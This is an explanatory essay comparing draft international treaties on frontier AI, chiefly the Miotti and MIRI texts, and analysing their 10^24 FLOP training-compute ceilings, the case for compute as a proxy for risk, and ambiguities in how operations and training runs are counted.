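# Prohibitions and compute limits in draft treaties on frontier AI

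## The draft texts and how to judge a drafted limit

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Some researchers expect the companies behind these models to go on to build artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and doubt that anyone could control it. They want governments to agree on a treaty that forbids or at least slows the attempt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, gives the usual case for a treaty over national law: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harm would cross borders, and competing states may neglect safety.

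Most advocates of a treaty only recommend one, but a few have written model treaty texts, with definitions, obligations and procedures. Private authors wrote all of these texts, and no state has adopted any of them, so they bind nobody. They are still worth reading closely, because anyone drafting a prohibition must decide exactly what a government would forbid and how a breach would be noticed, while a general call for strong limits can leave both questions open.

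### Texts written in articles

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set out a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" in fourteen articles, and revised it in September 2025. The treaty mainly caps compute, the amount of arithmetic used to produce a model. Each state must prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold". Between that threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold", developers may proceed if they can show safeguards such as outside audits and information security. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. The draft's institutional provisions are thin. The parties promise to report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and to negotiate in good faith about an agency that would verify compliance. A co-drafter who announced the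 text in a forum post, also titled *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, expressed interest in work that would strengthen it and describe the compute limits in more detail.

The most elaborate text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards extinction as a likely result of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, printed it in November 2025 as an appendix, with commentary and precedents. This MIRI draft aims at a halt, possibly for decades, in progress towards superintelligence, during which people could go on using today's AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit as the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues combine several limits, since a cap on computation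 alone would leave room for better algorithms:

- a ceiling on the compute of any training run;
- a lower threshold above which a run needs approval and monitoring;
- a ban on large groups of AI chips outside monitored facilities;
- restrictions on research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) explains that the institute modelled the opening article on Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

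*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is easy to confuse with the MIRI draft. It has much the same purpose but a different governing structure. Its fifteen-seat council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A Director-General could change the compute thresholds immediately where delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The drafters write that they are "not policymakers" and lack a grounding in international law, and they call their numerical thresholds guesses. Their wording deserves more scrutiny than their figures because poor wording is harder to fix than a wrong number.

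Miotti borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier AI proposal, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023). Scholefield and colleagues group Bilge's proposal with those styled as multilateral treaties. They say it would create an international commission, reserve training above one compute threshold for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, and ban all training above a much higher threshold.

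### Proposals without articles

Other authors describe what a treaty should do without drafting its text. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else on training runs above a set size. They say they do not address the rules that would enforce the moratorium.

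Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing the conditional AI safety treaty. Its compute threshold would trigger audits rather than act as a fixed ceiling, and states would have to pause a model's development if public AI safety institutes judged its risk unacceptable. Unlike Bilge and MAGIC, the proposal allows no exemption for an international laboratory. Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind it, holds that the treaty could work only if the United States and China joined.

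Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) argues for closing the "Gates" to human-level and superhuman general AI and building something else. *Chapter 8* (Aguirre 2025) proposes how to prevent such systems, still in the form of an essay. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is also a policy plan, and the campaign group ControlAI promotes it. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* gives a short list of requests, including compute thresholds that fall over time and a commission to monitor compliance.

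A few papers on the MIRI draft have since appeared. *The Closing Window* (2026) reduces the regime to a few rules and examines how governments might lose the ability to impose them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the objectives of such agreements and the exit from them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers ways of checking a ban on research but takes no position on where the boundary of forbidden research should be. That is reasonable for a study of verification, but a treaty has to define the boundary, because a laboratory director would need to know whether next month's project is allowed.

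### Training, FLOP and chips

Almost all these drafts start by limiting compute because of how developers make large models. A large model is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Their values are arbitrary at first, so the output is gibberish. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

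Developers call this first large stage pre-training. In post-training they adjust the parameters further, for instance by rewarding the model for solving problems. Using the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and it normally doesn't change the parameters.

No engineer writes a trained model's behaviour by hand, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably infer it from the parameters either. A rule triggered by dangerous behaviour therefore takes effect only once the dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to control every use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which is far more intrusive than controlling training alone. This is the main argument for placing the limit on training.

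The drafts measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The size of a run is its total number of FLOP, which drafters write as a power of ten because the totals are huge. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip and the reference chip in MIRI's texts, performs 990 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers. Most AI chips work faster on shorter, less exact numbers of 8 or 4 bits.

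Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the total number of operations. A thousand H100s at full speed for thirty days perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Real runs fall short of the rated speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use when they estimate costs, which would reduce the month's total to about 1.3 × 10²⁴. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the thousand chips would need about three months at that rate. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has and how long it used them can calculate an upper bound on the compute that went into its training runs.

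*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists data and algorithms alongside compute as sources of progress, but they are poor measures for a legal limit. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, found no objective method for measuring the amount and quality of training data, and they call a model's architecture hard to quantify. Compute, by contrast, depends on chips, which are expensive, specialised physical objects. Frontier training takes thousands of them, and few firms can make them. Hausenloy and colleagues add that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already track the size of training runs for business reasons.

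Compute also tracks what the drafters care about, though only loosely. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, among others, objects that these "laws" are only observations about past models, which limits their value as a guide to risk. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that their moratorium works only while compute remains a strong proxy for how advanced a model is, and they would lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

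### Three tests for a drafted limit

A limit is precise if its wording is clear enough that two honest lawyers given the same facts would agree, even in hard cases, on whether a party breached it. It is measurable if someone other than the offender can detect a breach. It is gameable if a party can obey the wording and still defeat the purpose. A limit can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, it can be precise but cover something that no inspector will ever see.

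The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which the annotated MIRI text cites as a precedent, shows that a limit can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. Its first article prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. The wording is precise. It counts an eye behind corrective lenses as unenhanced vision, and it covers weapons for which blinding is only one of several combat functions, so a state cannot excuse such a weapon by pointing to its other uses.

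Compliance with the blinding-laser article is harder to measure. Blinded soldiers are visible evidence that somebody used a laser, but the article depends on what the weapon's designers intended, and the proof of that is in the suspected state's files. A state could design a laser to burn out cameras and gunsights, know that it will blind people too, and argue that it was not designed to do so. The article also does not forbid developing or testing a blinding weapon. The annotators point to this gap, and they want their own prohibition to cover even the accidental creation of superintelligence.

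A road speed limit has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is precise and a camera can check compliance, but a driver who stays just below the limit on an icy bend obeys the rule while still driving dangerously. A ceiling on compute resembles the speed limit, while a ban on superintelligence as such is closer to the laser protocol.

The verb in a drafted limit matters as much as the number. In the Miotti draft, each state "undertakes to prohibit" systems above the ceiling. A government might claim to have done this by passing a law, although a later article also requires it to take appropriate enforcement measures. The annotated MIRI text requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. Under that wording, if a secret project on a state's territory succeeded, it would be hard to argue that the state had complied, even if its laws banned the project.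 On the agency and on ending an AI arms race, the Miotti draft requires the parties only to pursue negotiations in good faith, which a state could do for decades without any result.

### Where governments stand

States have so far agreed to much less than the drafters propose. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not address the scale of training.

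Domestic law also uses compute thresholds, but to impose obligations rather than to ban training. Scholefield and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which uses training compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which imposed reporting duties above a set size. Most proposed international agreements set lower thresholds than these laws do, some by several powers of ten.

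The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed in September 2026, sets no binding limit on compute or anything else. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, analyzes the one-page text in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The official would strike both words from any CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The accord therefore fails the test of precision, and the question of measurement does not arise. It uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

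Two of those companies made more specific suggestions on 30 November 2026, though neither proposed a treaty. OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI's proposed metrics include perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The limit would therefore depend on a property of the model, whereas the treaty drafters count the computation used to train it.

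Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that same evening. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Their bill comes closest to the drafters' aim, but an act of Congress would not bind China.

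Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist and that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They kept the sentence about political will when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2026). They therefore propose a staged version of the agreement, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and reaches the full set of limits only at the end.

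## The compute ceilings and the reasons for their numbers

The Miotti draft and the MIRI draft both set their ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes one a thousand times higher. The three proposals also apply their ceilings to different things.

| Text | Operative words | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Article II | States prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of artificial intelligence systems above the Moratorium Threshold" | 10²⁴ FLOP |
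| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | States ban any "training run exceeding the Strict Threshold" | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | States ban any "post-training run exceeding the Strict Post-training Threshold" | 10²³ FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | States impose "a hard limit on the total compute going into any AI model output" | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | States impose "a hard limit on the compute rate of AI model outputs" | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

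MIRI sets a lower ceiling for post-training mainly to cover models trained before the treaty, since their initial training can't be undone. Bilge's 2023 treaty also has two ceilings, and its joint laboratory is exempt from the lower one. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years. Aguirre describes it as a plan of categorical prohibitions that would channel all frontier development through one international body. He endorses it but expects it to need more political will than his own proposal.

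### An act, a thing or an output

Under Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above the ceiling or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A forbidden run usually takes weeks or months, so inspectors have some time to catch it while the chips are working. A party that discovers such a run must report it and halt it if it is still going, but Article IV does not oblige the party to delete the model that the run produced.

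Article II of Miotti's draft also prohibits possessing, transferring or using a system above the ceiling, wherever it came from. A state could not buy a model from a developer outside the treaty, or keep a stolen copy for its intelligence service. This closes a gap left by a ban on training alone, but violations are much harder to detect than training. A trained model is a file that fits on ordinary storage, and the file doesn't record how much computation went into it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend calculating training compute from a model's architecture and the amount of data used to train it. Someone who has only the file can work out the architecture, but not how much data the developer ran through the model.

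The word "systems" in Article II is also ambiguous. Heim and Koessler point out that there is no agreed line between a model and a system, and they use "system" for everything built around a model, including its calls to other models. Suppose a company trains five models with 3 × 10²³ operations each and links them into one product. Each model is below the ceiling, but together they took 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the treaty forbids the product. Miotti also bases the threshold on the compute "required to develop" a system, so a developer whose run wasted half its operations could argue that the wasted ones were not required.

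Another hard case is a run that has just begun. Under Miotti's Article II, a company that plans to use 5 × 10²⁴ operations has probably broken the rule on the first day, because it is already developing a system above the ceiling. Under a later article, however, states should be able to stop a run "before or immediately after it crosses" the ceiling, which suggests that the violation occurs at the crossing. Under the MIRI wording, the run does not exceed the ceiling until it passes 10²⁴ operations. That matters less in practice because the company must report the expected total in advance, and inspectors could refuse the run.

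Aguirre's limit applies to outputs. The total for each answer includes the operations used to produce it and those used to train every model that contributed to it. This settles the case of the five linked models, but a developer could still train an oversized model and leave it unused, and there would be no output to measure until somebody ran it. Aguirre's example of how to implement the plan deals with this by starting with a pause, in which the US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ operations.

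His second limit, which the other two ceilings lack, caps how fast an AI system may compute while it is running. The cap is 10²⁰ operations per second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision.

### The reasons for 10²⁴

In the treaty text, Miotti describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities and acknowledges that the thresholds are imperfect, but does not explain why he chose 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the same figure.

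They would prefer to limit training by what the finished model could do. Nobody can confidently predict this before training, but a developer can calculate the number of operations in advance. Heim and Koessler explain that this estimate tends to be good because a leading model can require tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies plan the run carefully for their own sake. A government can therefore refuse permission before the run starts.

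Scher and colleagues set their ceiling at a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They expect models below the ceiling to be safe with current algorithms, and they want a buffer in case the algorithms improve. Their evidence is that people have used models trained with a few times 10²⁴ operations without a catastrophe. This is some reason to think that smaller models built in the same way are safe, but it doesn't show how much compute would make a model dangerous.

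The buffer is thin. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has historically cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer in August 2026 could have matched DeepSeek-V3 with about 10²⁴ operations, which is the ceiling. The buffer lasts only if the treaty's restrictions on research slow this progress, or if the draft's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, lowers the ceiling.

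Scher and colleagues also prefer to err on the low side because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they believe that a ceiling set too high could end in extinction. This will persuade readers who accept their estimate of the stakes, but someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will give more weight to the useful models that a low ceiling would prevent.

The same reasoning might support an even lower ceiling, but that would be harder to enforce. The MIRI draft lets people keep groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a group, using 8-bit numbers and running at half its rated speed, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 73 days to reach 10²³. If governments lowered the ceiling to 10²³, they would therefore have to look for smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues think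 that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

They cite older treaties as precedents for using a numerical cap, which avoids disputes about what a qualitative one means. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships, which makes it a precedent for setting a cap below what states already have.

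The naval treaty is the closer parallel, because a warship's tonnage is only a rough guide to how well it fights, while a bomb's yield measures its destructive power fairly directly. A naval architect could fit better guns and engines into a ship of the same tonnage, much as an AI developer can get a better model out of the same number of operations.

### How far the ceiling lies below current practice

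The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the Miotti and MIRI ceiling. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required reports at 10²⁶, a hundred times the ceiling. The two drafts would therefore forbid some training runs that neither rule would require developers to report.

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. One was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They caution that developers publish too little about many models to estimate their training compute confidently.

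The 2025 figures give only a range for the largest runs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the frontier at 10²⁵ and treats 10²⁶ as above it. Aguirre, also in 2025, believed that no developer had yet reached 10²⁷. The largest runs were therefore at least roughly ten times the ceiling, but less than a thousand times. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used for leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Extrapolating that growth from March 2025 to October 2026 raises the lower figure to roughly ninety times the ceiling, though the true factor could well be larger.

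Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁴ would cost about $700,000 and one of 10²⁷ about $700 million. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds have the advantage of sparing small companies and academic researchers, who cannot afford large runs. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would lose much of that advantage, because a start-up or a well-funded university department could afford to exceed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes a threshold of 10²⁴ as the most cautious choice but says it may create unnecessary burdens.

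The number of projects a treaty would have to stop is also likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶, with more added each year than the year before. These forecasts assume no treaty. They suggest that the later governments adopt a ceiling of 10²⁴, the more developers will stand to lose from it.

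The thousandfold gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ equals about five years of growth at the rate Heim and Koessler report. It mostly reflects a difference of purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. Aguirre uses his ceiling as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence, and would deal with human-level systems mainly through strict legal liability and licensing. He says a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Anyone who wants the ceiling alone to prevent such systems should therefore prefer a number much closer to 10²⁴.

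### Whether compute tracks danger

These ceilings make sense only if models trained with more compute are generally more dangerous. Heim and Koessler divide this claim into three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to pose greater risks because people can misuse them for worse purposes and will rely on them more heavily.

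None of the links is exact. Researchers have found tasks on which larger models do worse, although on some of those tasks still larger models then did better. Capabilities can also appear to jump while the loss falls smoothly. The last link, from capability to risk, depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well institutions can respond. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk but still the best available way to decide which models a regulator should look at. Compute is easy to calculate, a developer knows it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. With the same algorithms, a developer cannot reduce compute without getting a weaker model.

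That defence works well for the initial filter they have in mind. Crossing the threshold triggers notification, tests and a risk assessment, and the results determine what else the developer must do. They compare this with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which 45 million monthly users trigger a duty to assess systemic risks. A mistake does fairly little harm under such a rule, because the developer of a large but harmless model only wastes some time on paperwork and testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise recommends compute as a first filter and describes it as an even less direct measure of risk than a model's capabilities.

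A ceiling does not allow for that correction, since there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, and that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. By contrast, Miotti, like Scher and colleagues, imposes the strictest possible requirement, a ban, at a tenth of the compute at which the EU asks for a notification. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Both drafts allow for this to some extent. The MIRI draft lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, and Miotti's planned agency could lift the ceiling once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the evidence could not come from testing the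 forbidden models.

Advocates of a pause reply that the filter approach relies too heavily on testing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for AI, argues that evaluations cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose, so they should not be the main trigger. Instead, they would play a supporting role, with regulators using the results to adjust the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the Coalition Technical Body would evaluate models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and could lower the ceiling if they proved more capable than expected. This division of labour is sensible because regulators would decide whether anyone should build larger models by testing ones that are probably safe.

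Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, rejects more of the case for compute thresholds. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. She calls the thresholds then in force "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also notes that no model in use in 2024 met the criterion in the American executive order, and concludes that the rule rested on a belief about future models and did nothing about the harms of existing ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for measuring FLOP.

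Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises some relevant challenges but misrepresents the existing regulations, which mostly use compute to decide who must report and test. This reply defends those regulations but not the ceilings proposed by Miotti and MIRI, which use compute to decide which models may exist. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to these proposals than to the rules she was writing about. However, her point about the executive order does not apply to the ceilings, since dozens of existing models exceed 10²⁴.

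Hooker and MIRI both believe that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker infers that a fixed compute limit is arbitrary, while Scher and colleagues at MIRI infer that the limit should be low. They disagree about how much harm a mistake could do. If training one model too many could be fatal and irreversible, an arbitrary but cautious limit is better than none. If the likely harms are serious but recoverable, a ban based on as crude a proxy as compute is hard to justify, and governments would do better to regulate the harms as they appear.

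Past models give some support to using compute as a proxy for capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, points out that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The relationship can be loose, though, since DeepSeek-V3 came near the state of the art with well under half the compute of the largest runs.

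Later research has concentrated on ways a model can become more capable with little or no extra training. One is to use more compute for inference, for example by letting the model reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it, which threatens the whole approach of limiting training compute. The gains often level off, and getting past the plateau takes a lot of research, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it. But the paper also reproduces a result from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, in which performance had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase.

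The MIRI ceiling does not restrict inference, because inference leaves the model's parameters unchanged and so falls outside the draft's definition of a training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the growing use of inference may be an early sign that their reliance on training compute is becoming less safe. Aguirre's ceiling covers inference in principle, since he counts the operations spent on an answer. That makes his limit harder to apply, because the total depends on how people use the model as well as on how the developer made it.

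*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds two more routes. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets comparable abilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. These methods weaken Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to circumvent. They had argued that algorithms improve through natural progress, not because developers want to evade the rules. That is plausible when the rule only requires a report, but a developer facing a ban has a much stronger reason to look for ways to get the same model with fewer operations.

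Some harms need so little compute that no usable ceiling would prevent them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the compute required for several "societal harm campaigns", such as those using mass-produced synthetic text, images and cloned voices, and found that current controls leave enough compute available for several of them. Every ordinary academic and business workload it measured needed more compute than any of the campaigns. With the compute for a single biomedical experiment, an attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a threshold low enough to stop the attacker would also stop the biomedical researchers. This is a good argument against presenting a compute ceiling as a general safety measure, but a weak one against the Miotti and MIRI drafts, because their main target is superintelligence and voice-cloning models aren't considered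 a step towards it.

Another kind of proxy is based on the developer instead of the model. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that regulation might apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research, or its total use of compute, passes a certain amount. This would cover a laboratory that trained many models just below a ceiling, as well as activities that no model-based threshold covers, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets. For a treaty, total compute is the better measure, because inspectors can count a government laboratory's chips but would have to take its word for its budget.

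## What counts towards the total

The draft treaties by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues both set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they define a FLOP differently, so one draft can allow a training run that the other forbids. Both are also unclear about which of a developer's computations count towards a given model's total. Depending on how a treaty body resolved these points, the total for the same model could vary by a factor of more than ten.

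### Number formats

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. A 32-bit number is more exact than a 16-bit one, but training tolerates a lot of rounding, so developers do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer. This saves time, since an H100 chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Drafters of a compute ceiling therefore have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

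Miotti defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations". Scher and colleagues count each run's operations both in 16-bit equivalents and in the format used, without conversion, and take the higher figure. Neither text gives a rate for converting between formats.

If operations are converted by bit length, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one and a quarter of a 32-bit one. N operations on b-bit numbers then count as N × b/32 under Miotti's definition, and as N or N × b/16, whichever is larger, under MIRI's. Conversion by bit length is an assumption, with some support in the MIRI draft, which rates chips by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers but does not extend that method to training runs. A treaty body could also convert by the time a chip needs for each kind of operation, and would get different results.

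A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers would use about as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 did. Under MIRI's terms, it comes to 1.5 × 10²⁴ as 16-bit equivalents and 3 × 10²⁴ as a plain count, and the higher figure is three times the ceiling. On a literal reading of Miotti's definition, the run contains no FLOP because it contains no 32-bit operations. A tribunal would probably reject that reading for defeating the treaty's purpose, since it would exempt most of the arithmetic in any large training run. But even when converted to 32-bit equivalents, the run comes to 7.5 × 10²³, which is below the ceiling.

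A run of 6 × 10²³ operations on 32-bit numbers would be lawful under Miotti's definition, which leaves the figure unchanged, but unlawful under MIRI's, which converts it to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits.

The European Union has a simpler rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to estimate training compute under the AI Act, count every operation equally, whatever its format.

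| Counting rule | 3 × 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits | 6 × 10²³ operations at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, read literally | 0 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Miotti, converted by bit length | 7.5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ |

When operations are converted by bit length, Miotti's ceiling is in effect twice as high as MIRI's for 16-bit training and four times as high for 8-bit training. Nothing in his text suggests that he intended this. His definition also gives developers an incentive to use shorter numbers, because each halving of the bit length doubles the number of operations that fit under the ceiling. MIRI's rule removes that incentive. It may be a little harsh on 8-bit training, where each operation is less precise, but that is reasonable for a ban meant to err on the low side.

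Scher and colleagues do not explain why they count longer formats at more than face value. One possible reason is that a programmer can sometimes pack several short numbers into a long one and process them with a single operation. A plain count, like the Commission's, would count this as only one operation.

MIRI's wording is still unclear for training runs that mix number formats, because "whichever is higher" could apply to the whole run or to each operation. Harvard Edge's *System Assumptions* describes a common arrangement in which the program works with 16-bit parameters and keeps a master copy in 32 bits. Suppose a run uses 6 × 10²³ operations at 8 bits and 3 × 10²³ at 32 bits. The plain count and the 16-bit equivalent are both 9 × 10²³, so the run is lawful if the rule applies to the whole run. Taking the higher figure for each operation gives 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. In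 ordinary training the two readings nearly agree, because the program updates the master copy only once for each large batch of text and the 32-bit share is therefore tiny. The drafters could still remove the doubt by adding the words "for each operation".

The word "operation" needs a definition too. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum in a single instruction. Engineers normally count this as two operations, and MIRI's formula for chip speed explicitly does the same. Miotti's draft has no such rule, so a developer could report a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations as 9 × 10²³ by counting each instruction once.

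A developer might also claim that arithmetic on whole numbers, which some AI chips can do very fast, is not "floating-point". California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, avoids this problem by setting its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The MIRI draft's reference to "mathematical operations" probably covers whole-number arithmetic, but Miotti's definition does not.

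### What MIRI calls a training run

Miotti does not define a training run, because his ceiling applies to systems. Scher and colleagues define the term as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", and list examples.

The process must optimise parameters, which excludes inference and testing a finished model. A bracketed note describes parameters as specifying how information moves through a neural network, so a program that learned in a very different way might have no parameters in the treaty's sense. However, the drafters write in their notes that limiting the definition of AI to today's methods would encourage researchers to look for new ones.

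"Gradient-based" describes the usual way of adjusting parameters. The phrase "or other search/learning methods" extends the definition to alternatives such as evolutionary search, in which a program makes random changes to the parameters and keeps the ones that help. A developer therefore could not avoid the ceiling by switching to one of these methods.

Pre-training and fine-tuning, the definition's first two examples, are easy to classify. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and usually more specialised set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference and can take up much of the computation. They seem to count towards the total, since the definition covers the whole "process".

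The inclusion of "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from games against copies of itself, supports the same reading, because playing the games is also inference. But a developer could have the model make a million attempts, store them in a file and train on the file a week later. Training on the file is certainly a training run, and the drafters don't say how to decide whether generating the attempts is part of that run.

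The list also includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far to shift the parameters at each step. To find good ones, developers train many trial models and compare them. If the whole search counts as one training run, 200 trials of 8 × 10²¹ operations total 1.6 × 10²⁴ and exceed the ceiling, even though each trial is too small to require reporting. This is the only item on the list that clearly adds up the computation used for separate models. "Large-scale" is undefined, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a search with twenty trials qualifies.

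The last example, curriculum training, means giving the model easy material first and harder material later. Its inclusion suggests that a developer cannot restart the count by calling each stage a new run.

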